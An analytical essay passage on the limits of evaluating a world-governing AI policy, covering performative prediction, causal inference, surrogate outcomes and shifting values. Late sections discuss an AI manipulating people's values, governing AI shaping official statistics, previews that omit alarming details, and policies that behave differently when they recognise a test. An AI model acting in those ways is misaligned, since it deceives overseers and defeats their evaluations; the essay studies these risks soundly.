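Organisations usually deal with changing data by retraining their models on the latest figures. Suppose a planning office publishes a forecast that θ thousand people will move to a town next year. Builders and employers prepare for that many people, and families follow the jobs, so the average number of arrivals is $10 + \varepsilon\theta$ thousand. Each year the office publishes the previous year's average as its new forecast.

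If ε is 0.5, a forecast of 10 thousand people brings 15 thousand, a forecast of 15 brings 17.5, and a forecast of 17.5 brings 18.75. The forecasts approach 20, where the forecast equals the outcome because $10 + 0.5 \times 20 = 20$, and they are within 0.1 of it after seven retrainings. If ε is 1.2, each retraining makes the next error larger. The forecasts start at 10, 22, 36.4 and 53.7, and reach about 260 after nine retrainings.

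Perdomo and colleagues call a model stable if retraining on the data it brings about would return the same model. They proved that repeated retraining always converges to a single stable model if

$$\varepsilon < \frac{\gamma}{\beta}$$

The sensitivity ε limits how far the distribution of outcomes can move when the model changes by one unit. The distance between two distributions is the smallest average shift in outcomes that turns one into the other. The number γ (unrelated to the discount factor, which has the same symbol) is the minimum curvature of the loss, which describes how sharply errors grow as the model moves away from its best setting. The number β limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change when the model or the data change. Higher sensitivity lets the data shift more when the model changes, and sharper curvature limits how far retraining then moves the model. Each retraining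 multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$. For the squared error in the town example, γ and β are equal, so the threshold for ε is 1.

At or above the threshold, retraining never settles in some worlds, and sometimes no stable model exists. Suppose a government prevents a fuel shortage whenever the forecast chance of one is at least 50%, and the shortage happens otherwise. A high forecast leads the government to prevent the shortage and a low one lets it happen, so both turn out wrong. An office that retrains on the latest outcome will alternate between forecasts of 0% and 100% forever.

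Beyond the threshold, convergence is no longer guaranteed, but some worlds may still settle. Perdomo and colleagues tested retraining on credit records from 18,357 people, simulating applicants who adjusted three of ten features, such as the number of open credit lines, to look safer. Full retraining converged within a few rounds at low sensitivity and failed to converge at high sensitivity. Changing the model only slightly after each deployment also converged at low sensitivity, even though none of the tested sensitivities met the condition for that method's guarantee.

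### Public predictions that come true

Economists looked for the point where a forecast and its outcome agree long before machine learning existed. Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, asked whether anyone can make a correct public prediction about people who will react to it. According to *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (Palacio-Vera, 2023), Grunberg and Modigliani wrote the outcome as $p = R(P)$, where $P$ is the public prediction and $R$ describes how the outcome depends on it. A correct public prediction exists if $R$ is continuous, meaning a slightly different prediction never causes a sudden jump in the outcome, and bounded, meaning the outcome stays within limits.

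To see why, suppose the prediction is a single number and the outcome must lie between 0 and 200. A prediction of 0 cannot be too high and a prediction of 200 cannot be too low, so if the outcome changes without jumps as the prediction rises, the two must be equal somewhere in that range. The fuel forecast has no such point because the government's reaction jumps at 50%.

The town with an ε of 1.2 violates the other condition, because arrivals can grow without limit. If the town has room for at most 200 thousand newcomers a year, a correct forecast exists again. A forecast of 200 thousand makes 250 thousand people want to come, but only 200 thousand find a place. The forecast is exactly right, but that doesn't make it desirable for the town to be full.

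This result refutes one simple argument against evaluating a governing policy, that any prediction about it would falsify itself. But the right prediction may still be hard to find. Palacio-Vera points out that forecasters would have to know all of $R$, including how far people will believe them, and might never find this out. Using a general model of markets under uncertainty, Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that a statistically correct public prediction may not even exist unless it uses only a very narrow class of data, even in an otherwise well-behaved economy.

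A prediction can also come true because people believe it. Palacio-Vera calls people "trackers" if they do what they expect others to do, as in a bank run. In a group of trackers, a forecaster whom everyone believes can make a correct public prediction even when no correct private one is possible. A governing AI could therefore build an excellent forecasting record because people trusted it, whether or not it understood them.

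An examiner of a governing policy would have to predict how people would respond to the policy's actions, even if the examiner kept the verdict secret so that the verdict itself changed nothing.

### A stable policy may not be the best one

A stable model does at least as well as any other model in the world that the stable model brings about. An optimal model has the lowest performative risk, so finding one requires judging each model in the world that it would bring about. In the town example, the stable forecast of 20 is also optimal, but stable models are not always optimal.

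Perdomo and colleagues describe a coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. In one version, the coin lands heads with probability $0.7 + 0.2\theta$, the forecaster announces a probability of $0.5 + \theta$, and the loss is the squared error. The stable choice is $\theta = 0.25$, where the announced and true probabilities are both 75% and the average loss is 0.1875. At the optimal choice, $\theta = 1/3$, the forecaster announces 83.3% while the true probability is only 76.7%, yet the average loss falls to 0.1833. The exaggerated forecast makes heads more likely and the coin easier to predict, which reduces the loss by more than the exaggeration adds. When a model has little effect on the outcomes it predicts, the stable and optimal models must be close together, under suitable assumptions about the loss.

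*Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2023) extended these ideas to policies that make a sequence of decisions. In its framework, the deployed policy affects both the scores for actions and the probabilities of moving from one situation to another. Let $V(\pi, \mu)$ be the value of policy π in the world that forms in response to policy μ. The value that matters for deployment, $J(\pi)$, is $V(\pi, \pi)$. But records made while μ was deployed are evidence about $V(\pi, \mu)$.

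Mandal and colleagues give an example with only two actions, which could be a farmer's choice between clover and wheat. Suppose clover improves the soil for wheat but loses value as the farmer grows more of it. If the farmer plants clover a fraction θ of the time, clover scores $0.5 - 0.2\theta$ and wheat scores $0.5 + 0.2\theta$. A farmer who plants clover a quarter of the time gets 0.45 for clover and 0.55 for wheat, an average of 0.525.

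An analyst with unlimited records from this farm would estimate the value of planting only wheat at 0.55 and recommend the change. But once the farmer stops planting clover, the soil gets worse and the value falls to 0.5. The estimate is wrong because it describes wheat grown in soil that clover had improved, even though the records meet the usual standards. They cover both actions well, each decision stands alone, and no hidden information affected the farmer's choices. Planting only wheat is also the stable policy, so a farmer who kept retraining on the latest records could settle on it permanently.

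Mandal and colleagues require the world to respond smoothly to the policy in order to guarantee that repeated retraining converges in their setting. They also add a penalty on policies that spend nearly all their time on a few situations and actions. The penalty their proof requires grows with the fourth power of the effective horizon, so a horizon ten times as long needs a penalty 10,000 times as strong if nothing else changes. A stronger penalty makes the resulting policy reflect less of the score that people originally cared about.

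### Worlds that remember

In their original distribution map, Perdomo and colleagues assume that the same model deployed in two different years will produce the same distribution both times. *Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments* (Rank, Triantafyllou and colleagues, 2024) lets the world depend on its previous state as well as on the current policy.

Suppose arrivals in the town change slowly. Each year's number is nine-tenths of the previous year's number plus one-tenth of $10 + 0.5\theta$, the number that would eventually come if the forecast stayed at θ. After the office changes its forecast, arrivals take 29 years to move 95% of the way to their new level. If the office instead publishes the previous year's number as its forecast every year, starting from 10, arrivals take about 90 years to get within 0.1 of 20, compared with seven retrainings when arrivals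 depended only on the current forecast.

Rank and colleagues prove that retraining can still converge if the memory fades. Under any fixed policy, the world in their model approaches the same limit wherever it started. For one version of retraining, the bound on the number of rounds rises about tenfold when the strength of the memory rises from 0.9 to 0.99. At 1, the past may never fade, and convergence is not guaranteed. As with forgetting in off-policy evaluation, the result does not cover the lasting effects of government.

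The world also changes for reasons that have nothing to do with the policy. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, therefore combine two sources of data:

$$\mathcal{D}_t(\theta) = (1-\alpha_t)\,\mathcal{D}(\theta) + \alpha_t P_t$$

$P_t$ is the part of the world that the model does not affect at time $t$, and $\alpha_t$ is its share of the whole. If $P_t$ is steady, it can make retraining easier. Suppose a quarter of the data in the town with an ε of 1.2 came from a steady outside source. Each retraining would then multiply the distance to the stable forecast by 0.9 instead of 1.2, and the forecasts would settle. If $P_t$ changes unpredictably, the stable forecast keeps moving, and retraining on the latest data is ineffective.

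A governing policy would probably make α small, because it would leave few institutions outside its influence. Foreign competitors, independent courts and voters limit how much any one decision by an ordinary government can change the country. The more authority a policy has, the fewer such limits remain to keep the world stable while people learn the policy's effects.

### The robot that walks or runs

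Under some conditions, an analyst can predict before deployment how a policy will change the world it acts in. In *Off-Policy Evaluation for Action-Dependent Non-Stationary Environments* (2023), Chandak, Shankar and colleagues call a change passive if outside factors cause it, active if the agent's past actions cause it, and hybrid if both do. In their example, a robot can do a daily task by walking, for a score of 8, or by running, for a score of 10. Running wears out the motors, which lowers the next day's score for both walking and running.

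Suppose each day of running lowers all later scores by 1%. On any given day, running still scores 25% more than walking, so it will always win a one-day test. But from the 24th day, a robot that always runs scores less per day than one that has always walked, and after 48 days its total is lower too. Over a year, the running robot scores about 975 and the walking robot 2,920. An analyst who assumed that the wear happens however the robot moves, like rust, would keep recommending running and make the damage worse.

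Chandak and colleagues' method, OPEN, uses importance sampling twice. It first estimates how well the target policy would have done in each past period. The records show how that performance changed while the logging policy was acting, which may be quite different from how it would change under the target policy. OPEN therefore reweights the records again to estimate how performance would change from one period to the next if the target policy were acting. It then fits a trend to these estimates and extends it into the future.

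In one simulation, the records came from a robot that mostly walked, while the target policy made it run more often. From 2,000 past episodes, OPEN correctly predicted that performance would fall faster after deployment than it had in the records. It also often did better than the older methods in other simulations, including one of air ambulances that wore out with use while the number of emergencies rose and fell. OPEN's errors could still be large when conditions changed quickly. These results are a counterexample to the broad claim that nobody can evaluate a policy that changes its own world.

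OPEN assumes what Chandak and colleagues call higher-order stationarity, which means the world may change but the way it changes must stay the same. The policy's past performance must also be enough to predict how its performance will change next. Two pension schemes could violate this condition if both paid the same pensions this year, one out of contributions and the other by selling its last assets. Chandak and colleagues warn that if changes are arbitrary, it may be impossible to make any informative prediction of a policy's future performance, even when all the changes are passive. OPEN also needs coverage, which means the robot that collected the data must sometimes have run.

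### Looking for something that does not change

The economist Robert Lucas's 1976 paper *Econometric Policy Evaluation* criticised governments' use of statistical models of the economy to evaluate public policies. The equations in these models summarise people's decisions about saving, hiring and so on. People base those decisions partly on the public policy they expect, so a new public policy will change the equations economists use to evaluate it. This argument is now known as the Lucas critique.

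Lucas began with the fact that prices and wages tend to rise faster in booms than in slumps. It does not follow that permanent inflation would produce a permanent boom. Lucas remarked that economists had once seen this inference as an obvious fallacy but had recently made it a cornerstone of their theory of economic policy. One problem with it is that a firm may expand because it mistakes a general rise in prices for extra demand for its own goods. If inflation becomes permanent, the firm will learn to expect it and stop making that mistake. The old records would still be accurate, but they would describe firms that did not expect inflation.

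The Lucas critique shows that a relationship may change under a new public policy, but not how much it will change. Some Keynesian economists doubted that the critique explained the inflation and unemployment of the 1970s. If the policy changes how people behave only slightly, the old equations may still be good enough. Economists who expect a large change usually try to model more basic factors, such as people's preferences and the available technology, and calculate from them how people would behave under the new public policy. Like Chandak and colleagues, they accept that behaviour will change and look for an underlying rule that stays the same.

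For the robot, that rule comes from the physics of its motors, which is the same whether it walks or runs. A comparable rule for a governing policy is much harder to find. How people respond to a new tax depends on whether they trust the courts and whether they can move abroad, and a governing policy would have authority over both. It could also change technology by redirecting research, and people's preferences might change too. An economist could still look for a rule that governs these deeper changes, but the evidence would have to come from a period when no governing policy existed.

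### Putting everything into the state

A mathematician could object that performativity is just a sign of an incomplete description. The robot's world seems to change only because the description leaves out the wear on its motors. If the state includes wear, the same action in the same state always leads to each result with the same probability. A large enough description of society would likewise include trust in the courts, people's expectations and whatever else affects their behaviour, so their response to a governing policy would be an ordinary step from one state to the next. Perdomo and colleagues accept that any case of performative prediction can be written as a reinforcement learning problem.

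The objection is correct as a matter of definition. A governing policy can have a definite value even if it transforms the world, so premise 2 does not make the question meaningless. But that value is hard to estimate. Chandak and colleagues consider treating all of history as one long episode of a single "mega" process, but they argue that the standard methods for such a process assume that every state can always recur. In public health, their example, nobody can go back to past years and try a different treatment policy.

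Adding detail to the description makes this problem worse. If analysts describe the world with just 40 yes-or-no facts, it has more than a trillion possible states. A world that entered a new one every day would take about three billion years to pass through them all. An evaluation needs data only on the states that the governing policy would reach, but many of those never occurred under any earlier government. The records cover only the single path the world has taken, so they contain no data on these states.

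Analysts can make states recur by leaving out detail, for example by describing each year only by its inflation and unemployment rates. Two years may then count as the same state even though people remembered a currency collapse in only one of them. The same public policy could have different effects in those two years, so the rule that determines the next state would seem to change again.

Sometimes all the important effects of a policy work through a few measurable quantities that recur or that people can reproduce. An engineer, for example, can measure the wear on a motor, build 50 robots and run each to a different level of wear. A reservoir passes through most of its possible levels every few years. In such cases the mathematician's objection succeeds in practice, and performativity is no great obstacle to evaluation. To use this reply for a governing policy, its defenders would have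 to name such quantities and show that nothing else important changes when they stay the same.

### Retraining requires deployment

The convergence theorems show that repeated retraining can lead to a stable policy even when nobody knows the distribution map, but this process requires a series of real deployments, with an evaluation after each one. Each round of retraining needs data from $\mathcal{D}(\theta_t)$, and those data do not exist until people are acting on model $\theta_t$. For policies, Mandal and colleagues likewise point out that a learner can observe the new world only through the policy it has just deployed.

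Gathering data from real deployments can be acceptable for a navigation app. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) notes that traffic will probably settle into a new pattern within hours of new route recommendations. A change in a bank's lending model may take years to have its full effect, because applicants learn only gradually how to respond to it. When the data must come from real deployments and people adapt slowly, finding a good model may take impractically long. Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no solution to this problem.

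They distinguish such cases from those in which somebody already knows the distribution map well enough to simulate it. Retraining many times then takes few resources and does no harm. But they know of no work that has collected a distribution map from real-world experiments. Researchers typically start with artificial data or a fixed set of real records, then add an assumed rule for how people respond. The credit experiment by Perdomo and colleagues, for example, used real financial records and simulated reactions, so it shows how retraining behaves if people react as assumed.

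Even after a real deployment, it is easier to check that a model is stable than that it is optimal. Kehrenberg and colleagues explain that checking stability requires only the world that the model itself brought about, while certifying optimality requires comparing the model with every alternative in the world that the alternative would have brought about. Someone who examined a governing policy after many years in power might therefore find that it was stable, meaning that no adjustment would improve it in the world it had made. The same could be true of the farmer who grows only wheat, so this finding would not show that the policy was optimal.

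In the town example, the early forecasts did little harm. With a governing policy, each round would put an imperfect policy in charge of the world, and the next would start from whatever condition the last one left. Some of the early policies might also remove people's ability to carry out the next round.

If someone knew the sensitivity ε in advance, they could limit the effect of performativity without deploying anything. Suppose the loss changes by at most $L$ when a case changes by one unit. The definition of sensitivity then implies that the error from testing model θ on data collected under model θ′ is at most

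$$L \times \varepsilon \times \lVert \theta - \theta' \rVert$$

where the last factor is the distance between the two models. If $L$ is 1, ε is 0.1 and the models are 2 units apart, performativity can change the result by at most 0.2. A new model that beat a required standard by more than that in an ordinary test would still meet it after deployment, so far as performativity is concerned. Premise 2 therefore cannot by itself establish that no useful bound exists. That depends on how strongly the world responds and how far the new policy is from the old one.

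For a small amendment to a tax code, both numbers may be low, and past amendments provide evidence about how people respond. A governing policy would be very far from anything now in force. Most of the available evidence about sensitivity comes from much smaller changes, so an analyst using it would have to assume that the response grows in proportion to the size of the change, from an amendment up to a complete transfer of authority. A trial in one province could provide better evidence, but it might miss effects that appear only when every province has the same ruler.

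## What would count as a correct result

Even if an analyst correctly predicted how the world would respond to a governing policy and concluded that the policy was good, people could learn whether to trust such conclusions only by checking some of them against what happened. A weather forecaster who often announces a 70% chance of rain can count how many of those days were wet. According to premise 3, nobody can do the equivalent for a governing policy, because there is no agreed score and no ground truth. There are four separate reasons to believe this: people see only one history, the important results may come decades later, the policy may change the people who judge it, and people disagree about what a good result is.

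### Only one history happens

Suppose the reservoir operators save water and the reservoir fills, for a total score of 5 + 10 = 15. Releasing would have given them 18 if the reservoir had filled anyway and 10 if it had not. They will never find out which, because they can't live through the same two years again. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, named this the fundamental problem of causal inference. Holland defined the effect of a treatment $t$ on a unit $u$, which may be a person, a field or a country, as

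$$Y_t(u) - Y_c(u)$$

where $Y_t(u)$ is the outcome with the treatment and $Y_c(u)$ is the outcome with some alternative $c$. Nobody can observe both for the same unit.

Holland accepted that people can learn about causes, and he described two approaches, both of which depend on assumptions that nobody can fully test. A scientist can assume that a thing behaves the same way every time, as people do when they flick a light switch twice and decide that it controls the lamp. If the lamp had been flickering on its own all evening, flicking the switch would prove little. A statistician can treat some members of a large group, leave the others alone and compare the averages.

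A single country is a hard case for both, since it changes from year to year and there is only one of it. Abadie, Diamond and Hainmueller (2015), in *Comparative Politics and the Synthetic Control Method*, used a compromise to estimate what reunification in 1990 did to the West German economy. No other country was similar enough to serve as the comparison, so they built one, called a synthetic control, by averaging several. If $w_j$ is the weight on country $j$, the estimated effect in year $t$ is

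$$Y_{\text{West Germany},\,t} - \sum_j w_j\, Y_{j,\,t}$$

The weights cannot be negative and must add up to 1. The researchers choose them so that the weighted average resembles West Germany before 1990 in income, inflation, schooling and a few other respects. The best match was a mixture of Austria, the United States, Japan, Switzerland and the Netherlands, with Austria given the largest weight. Over the 1980s, output per person averaged $15,809 in West Germany and $15,802 in the mixture, according to a table in the researchers' *Erratum* (2025). By 2003, output per person was about 12% higher in the mixture than in the real West Germany.

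In the 2011 draft of their article, Abadie and colleagues tested whether the method finds effects where there are none by pretending that reunification happened in 1970 or 1980. West Germany and its synthetic control stayed close together after both false dates. Francis (2025), in *A Replication of "Comparative Politics and the Synthetic Control Method"*, objects that the study left out countries that did badly in the 1990s, which could make reunification look more costly. But the 2011 draft had already reported that the countries excluded for economic shocks (Finland, Sweden and Ireland) get a weight of zero when they are put back in.

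A synthetic control can recover a good deal about one country if there are others to build it from. Abadie (2021) lists further requirements. The comparison countries must not have had the same treatment, and the treatment of the one country must not affect them. If reunification also hurt Austria, the synthetic control is poorer than it should be and the estimate understates the damage. The treated country also must not be too unusual. Switzerland was the richest country in the sample for most of the period before 1990, and no average of poorer countries can reproduce it.

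A governing policy would treat every country at once, leaving no untreated countries whose outcomes could be averaged for comparison. The only remaining comparison is with the world's own past, which requires assuming that the world would have carried on as before without the policy.

Suppose that without an AI government the chance of nuclear war is 1% a year, and that an AI governs for ten years without a war. Ten peaceful years would have had a probability of $0.99^{10}$, or about 90%, without the AI, so they are only weak evidence that it prevented a war. Someone who was initially 50% sure that the AI had removed the danger, and otherwise thought it had made no difference, should be about 52.5% sure after those ten years and 73% sure after a peaceful century. The calculation also depends on the 1% figure, which is a guess about what would have happened without the AI.

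### Results that arrive decades late

Researchers can wait for a slow effect to appear, which Abadie calls obvious but unsatisfying, or use an early outcome as a stand-in. Doctors use such a stand-in when they judge a cancer drug by whether tumours shrink. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2019) combines several early outcomes into one prediction of the late one. The paper tests this method on a California job-training experiment with nine years of results. Employment in the first six quarters would have been enough to estimate the effect on average long-term employment, with standard errors 35% smaller.

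A simplified version shows how the method works. Suppose old records show that 80% of people who found work early had a job nine years later, compared with 40% of people who did not. In a new experiment, training raises the share who find work early from 50% to 60%. The predicted long-term employment rates are

$$\text{without training: } 0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.4 = 60\%$$

$$\text{with training: } 0.6 \times 0.8 + 0.4 \times 0.4 = 64\%$$

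so training seems to add four percentage points, and nobody has had to wait nine years.

*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) sets out three conditions for estimating a treatment's effect on a late outcome from early ones. First, no hidden factor in the experiment may influence both who gets the treatment and how they fare, and random assignment ensures this. Second, the treatment must affect the late outcome only through the early ones. Third, the early outcomes must predict the late one equally well in the old records and in the new experiment.

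Suppose the training prepared people for an industry that then shrank, so that only 70% of the trained people who found work early still had a job after nine years. Long-term employment with training would be 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 58%, lower than without training. Statisticians call this reversal the surrogate paradox. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) explains that a hidden cause of both early and late success can also produce it. If energetic people tend both to find work early and to keep it, the old records make an early job look more helpful than it is for someone who got it through the programme.

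How often this happens is an empirical question, and internet companies have the most experience with it. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) collected the views of 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities. They thought effects rarely change from good to bad, or from bad to good, between the short run and the long run. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023) found that in 200 experiments at Netflix, a decision made after two weeks would have matched one made after two months 95% of the time. It concluded that the gain from faster testing was probably worth the loss of reliability.

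Early results don't always predict later ones. Facebook switched off some of its quality controls, including the one against clickbait, for a random group of users. After a month these users were more active by most measures, but after two years they were less active. The experts also warned that the simplest stand-in, an early reading of the same measure, can predict poorly when a company launches a new product or radically changes an old one. Large platforms run at least 10,000 experiments a year, yet Sigerson and colleagues say that few have enough long ones to learn which stand-ins to trust. No one has completed a long experiment on a world-governing policy.

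A hard case would be an AI government that raises incomes, shortens hospital waits and improves children's test scores within five years of taking over. In the historical records, countries with figures like these were usually still doing well fifty years later. But those countries had people who knew how to run the power grid and who trained their successors. Under the AI, the engineers retire and nobody replaces them, because the AI does the job better. In the fiftieth year the AI develops a fault, and no one alive knows how to run the grid.

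The early figures were accurate but did not measure a second effect of the policy. An analyst who foresaw this effect could add the number of trained engineers to the list of stand-ins. That would help meet the second condition but make the third harder to meet, because there are no records of a rich, healthy and well-schooled country with no human engineers.

### When the policy changes its judges

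Asking people after fifty years under the policy would not necessarily settle whether its result was correct, because the policy would have helped shape who they are. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) studied this problem in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, using a model in which a person's state of mind, θ, determines how that person scores each action. An AI's action can change θ as well as the outside world, so a person may score the same action differently depending on what the AI has already done.

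In one example, an AI can either expose a man called Bob to conspiracy theories ten times or leave him alone, which scores 0. Bob dislikes the idea and scores exposure at −100, but the first exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist who scores each further one at +100. The ten exposures total −1,000 by Bob's original values and +1,000 by his new ones. If Bob scores each exposure when it happens, the total is −100 + 900 = 800, so an AI that maximised his satisfaction as it went along would choose to convert him.

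The numbers alone do not determine whose values should count. Most readers will side with the original Bob, but Carroll and colleagues point out that the same numbers could describe a child who hates the first violin lesson and loves all the later ones. In that case, the influence seems welcome.

The same thing could happen to a whole society. Suppose people today score a year with elections at 2 and a year without them at −10. A governing AI abolishes elections. For 25 years people keep their old values. By then a generation has grown up with schools and news that the AI runs, and people score a year without elections at 8 and a year with them at −2. If the AI had not taken over, elections would have continued and values would have stayed as they were. Over a century the totals are:

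| Whose values score each year | AI governs | AI does not govern |
|---|---|---|
| People before deployment | −1,000 | 200 |
| People living at the time | 350 | 200 |
| People at the end of the AI's century | 800 | −200 |

The outcome is bad by the old values and good by the new ones. If people score each year as they live it, the AI's total is lower than the alternative's until the 75th year and higher after that, so the answer depends on the horizon. Carroll and colleagues prove something similar for a simple class of worlds with two possible sets of values, where people can't return from the second to the first. If the average score after the change is higher than any achievable without it, an AI that maximises the scores people give at the time will always bring the change about over a long enough horizon, and a governing policy would have a very long one.

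An analyst could know every number in this example and still not know which row to use. Adding people's values to the description of the world's state, as the mathematician proposed to do with trust and expectations, does not help. Carroll and colleagues note that this makes changes in values predictable without settling which values to use for scoring.

They compare eight rules for choosing and find that each can go wrong. Scoring everything by people's initial values can lock those values in, and it can be cruel. In one example, Derek longs to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. An AI faithful to his original ambition would keep encouraging him to write while he was miserable. Scoring by final values gives an AI a reason to manipulate people. Scoring by the values people would have developed without the AI gives up any improvement the AI might have helped them make. For a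 governing policy, this third rule also runs into Holland's problem, because nobody would see how values developed in a world without the policy.

The most cautious of the eight rules requires that every set of values a person could come to hold rates the policy at least as highly as inaction:

$$\mathrm{EU}_\theta(\pi) \ge \mathrm{EU}_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}}) \quad \text{for every } \theta$$

$\mathrm{EU}_\theta(\pi)$ is the expected total score of policy π according to values θ, and $\pi_{\text{noop}}$ is the policy of doing nothing. The AI that abolished elections fails this test because it scores −1,000 under people's old values, while inaction scores 200. A great advantage of the test is that nobody has to decide which values are right. But in Bob's case only inaction passes, and it would be hard to design a policy that affected everything without including measures that are a loss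 under some possible set of values.

Later approval is not always the product of manipulation. Most people now approve of the abolition of slavery, which many slave-owning societies fought to prevent, and an examiner who always favoured the earlier values would have to side with the slave owners. The important question seems to be how people changed their minds, for instance whether they heard the other side and could have changed back. An examiner could investigate some of this, but it would be much harder if a single AI ran all the schools.

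### Who decides the score, and who measures it

Even people whose values never changed would disagree about what a government should achieve. Suppose three regions share a river and must choose between a dam, more farmland and a nature reserve. The north ranks them in that order. The middle region prefers farmland, then the reserve, then the dam. The south prefers the reserve, then the dam, then farmland. Two regions out of three prefer the dam to farmland, two prefer farmland to the reserve, and two prefer the reserve to the dam. Whichever plan is chosen, a majority of regions prefers another, even though each region has clear preferences. Officials could break the deadlock by giving points to each rank and more weight to the larger regions, but people who dislike the result will dispute the rule.

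Some writers hope to avoid such disputes by asking what everyone would want with better information and more time to think, an idea known as coherent extrapolated volition. One reader commenting on *Superintelligence 15* suggested that this could work even if an AI's creators were mistaken about human values. Carroll and colleagues count coherent extrapolated volition among the rules that privilege one set of values. They see nothing wrong with that if the chosen values lead to good behaviour, but somebody has to choose the values first, and the dispute is about which ones to choose.

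Agreement on what to measure does not end the argument either, even when nobody is falsifying anything, as in the dispute over the German study. Abadie and colleagues used a standard measure, output per person, but labelled the figures as constant 2002 dollars when they were in each year's dollars. They corrected the label in an erratum and noted that adjusting both series by the same price index leaves the percentage gap unchanged. Francis used series that had already been adjusted for prices, which can differ with the choice of reference year. Of 44 possible reference years, only eight gave a result that was significant at the 10% level, meaning roughly that at most one country in ten would show so large a gap by chance.

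Governments also produce many of the figures people use to judge them. Abadie and colleagues estimated the effect of German reunification only on West Germany. They considered a similar estimate for the east questionable, partly because of doubts about the quality of official East German statistics before 1990. Researchers could see that problem because other states kept their own records. A governing AI would run every statistical office, and it could make the figures unreliable without lying. For example, it could decide, for defensible reasons, that people who had stopped looking for work were not unemployed, and no foreign agency would publish a different number.

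### Asking the AI for a preview

If outcomes are hard to score afterwards, people might use Bostrom's preview to score the AI's description of those outcomes beforehand. Katja Grace, who wrote the *Superintelligence 15* guide, objected that the AI may not know which details would alarm people.

An AI that plans to reform public holidays might know that people would hate to lose New Year, in which case it can leave New Year alone without asking. If it is unsure, it can mention the change in a preview of the plan and people can object, so the preview is useful. But the AI might believe that holidays exist only to give people rest, and plan to give everyone more days off, spread evenly through the year so that no two members of a family are free together. Its preview lists 20% more holiday but leaves out the scattered dates, which the AI considers a scheduling detail, and people approve the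 plan.

Grace concluded that a preview helps mainly in the middle case, where the AI knows that some feature of its plan might bother people but isn't sure. People could also question the AI instead of relying on its summary. Suppose a plan has a million details, ten of them disastrous, and examiners ask about 1,000 details at random. They have about a 1% chance of finding at least one of the ten. If each question were a hundred times more likely to find one, that chance would be about 63%. Careful questioning could therefore help a lot, but the examiners would have to suspect roughly where the trouble was. They would also be relying on the AI's forecast of its own effects, and a persuasive enough description could change their values before anything had been built.

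### Judging without ground truth

A critic could reply that people have always had to judge governments under these conditions. When the American states debated their new constitution in 1787 and 1788, they could not observe the alternative. The results would take generations to appear, the new institutions would shape the citizens who judged them, and the states disagreed about what they wanted. Their decision was still far from arbitrary. They had lived with the faults of an earlier arrangement, they knew the histories of other republics, and they could read the text to see who could remove whom from office.

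This reply shows that a lack of ground truth does not by itself make it irresponsible to set up a government, so premise 3 could not support a ban on deployment without the other premises. It does not show that such judgements are accurate. The German constitution of 1919 was one of the most democratic of its time, and its emergency powers helped bring down the republic within fifteen years. It was reasonable to adopt constitutions on such uncertain grounds largely because human beings with familiar weaknesses and limited powers would run them, and others could amend or replace them later. The Americans added a bill of rights within a few years. The rules for removing a governing AI could be just as clear on paper, but nobody has centuries of experience of how such AIs behave when someone tries to remove them.

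People also agree about catastrophes much more than about ideals. The three regions on the river cannot settle on a plan, but they would all reject one that poisoned the water. Examiners could therefore drop the full score and ask only how likely a policy is to cause something nearly everyone would call a disaster, such as mass famine or human extinction. This would remove much of the disagreement over the score. The judges' changing values would also matter less, since few values people might plausibly come to hold would favour a famine. Examiners would not need a synthetic control to classify human extinction as a bad result.

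That does weaken premise 3, because people come close to agreeing on a standard when the only grades are disaster and no disaster. But that standard does not cover the century without elections, which some people would call a catastrophe and others an improvement, and much of what people fear from an AI government is similarly disputed. The delay also remains, because a policy that will cause a famine in its eightieth year has the same clean record after ten years as one that never will. And Holland's problem returns if the world without the AI is dangerous too, since a 5% risk of disaster under the AI would favor deployment if the risk without it were 10%, but not if it were 1%.

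People can judge whether a decision was made fairly without knowing its outcome. Lawyers can tell whether a trial was fair without knowing whether the defendant committed the crime, by asking whether both sides were heard, whether the judge had an interest in the result and whether there was a right of appeal. People could ask similar questions about a proposal to put an AI in charge, including who made the decision and whether those who lost the vote could refuse, and they could answer most of them before deployment. This matters for objections like Amodei's, which concern self-determination. If a company unilaterally installed its AI as ruler, people could call that illegitimate without estimating $J(\pi)$.

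A fair trial can convict an innocent person, and a fair vote can choose a disastrous policy, so having the right to try a policy doesn't make it a good one. Fair procedure helps produce good policy mainly when it continues after the decision, because appeals and elections let people find and correct mistakes. For a world-governing AI, that would require courts and voters that the AI did not control, so its authority would have to be limited.

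## When a policy can tell a test from the real thing

Even if everybody agreed on a score and could observe every outcome, a test would be informative only if the policy behaved the same way in deployment. In 2015 American regulators announced that software in Volkswagen's diesel cars detected when an official emissions test was under way and reduced pollution until it ended. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. The laboratories' instruments were accurate and nobody disputed the limit, but the test results did not show how much the cars polluted in normal driving.

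This problem is separate from performativity, in which the same action has different effects once the policy is in charge. Here each action may have the effects that analysts predicted, but the policy takes different actions in power than it took in the test, so a forecast based on the test is still wrong. The policy itself need not change for this to happen, because it receives different observations in a test than it does when it has real authority.

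### Unfamiliar inputs and recognised tests

Sometimes behaviour differs only because deployment brings inputs that the tests left out. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, gives the example of a self-driving car that testers rarely drove in snow but a customer drives every day in a snowy region. The car may do badly there, but its software has not detected a test and acted on it, as the software in the Volkswagen case did.

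If testers think of a condition the policy hasn't encountered, they can test it there, for example by taking the car somewhere snowy. A policy that recognizes and responds to being tested is harder to deal with, because anything the testers stage is also a test. They can try to remove the signs that reveal a test, but they first have to find out which signs the policy responds to.

A policy can behave differently in a test without any plan to deceive. An AI trained on thousands of graded exercises might take more care over tasks that look like exercises. It might also take less care, since nobody gets hurt in a simulation. A policy that recognises a test can therefore look better or worse than it would be in use.

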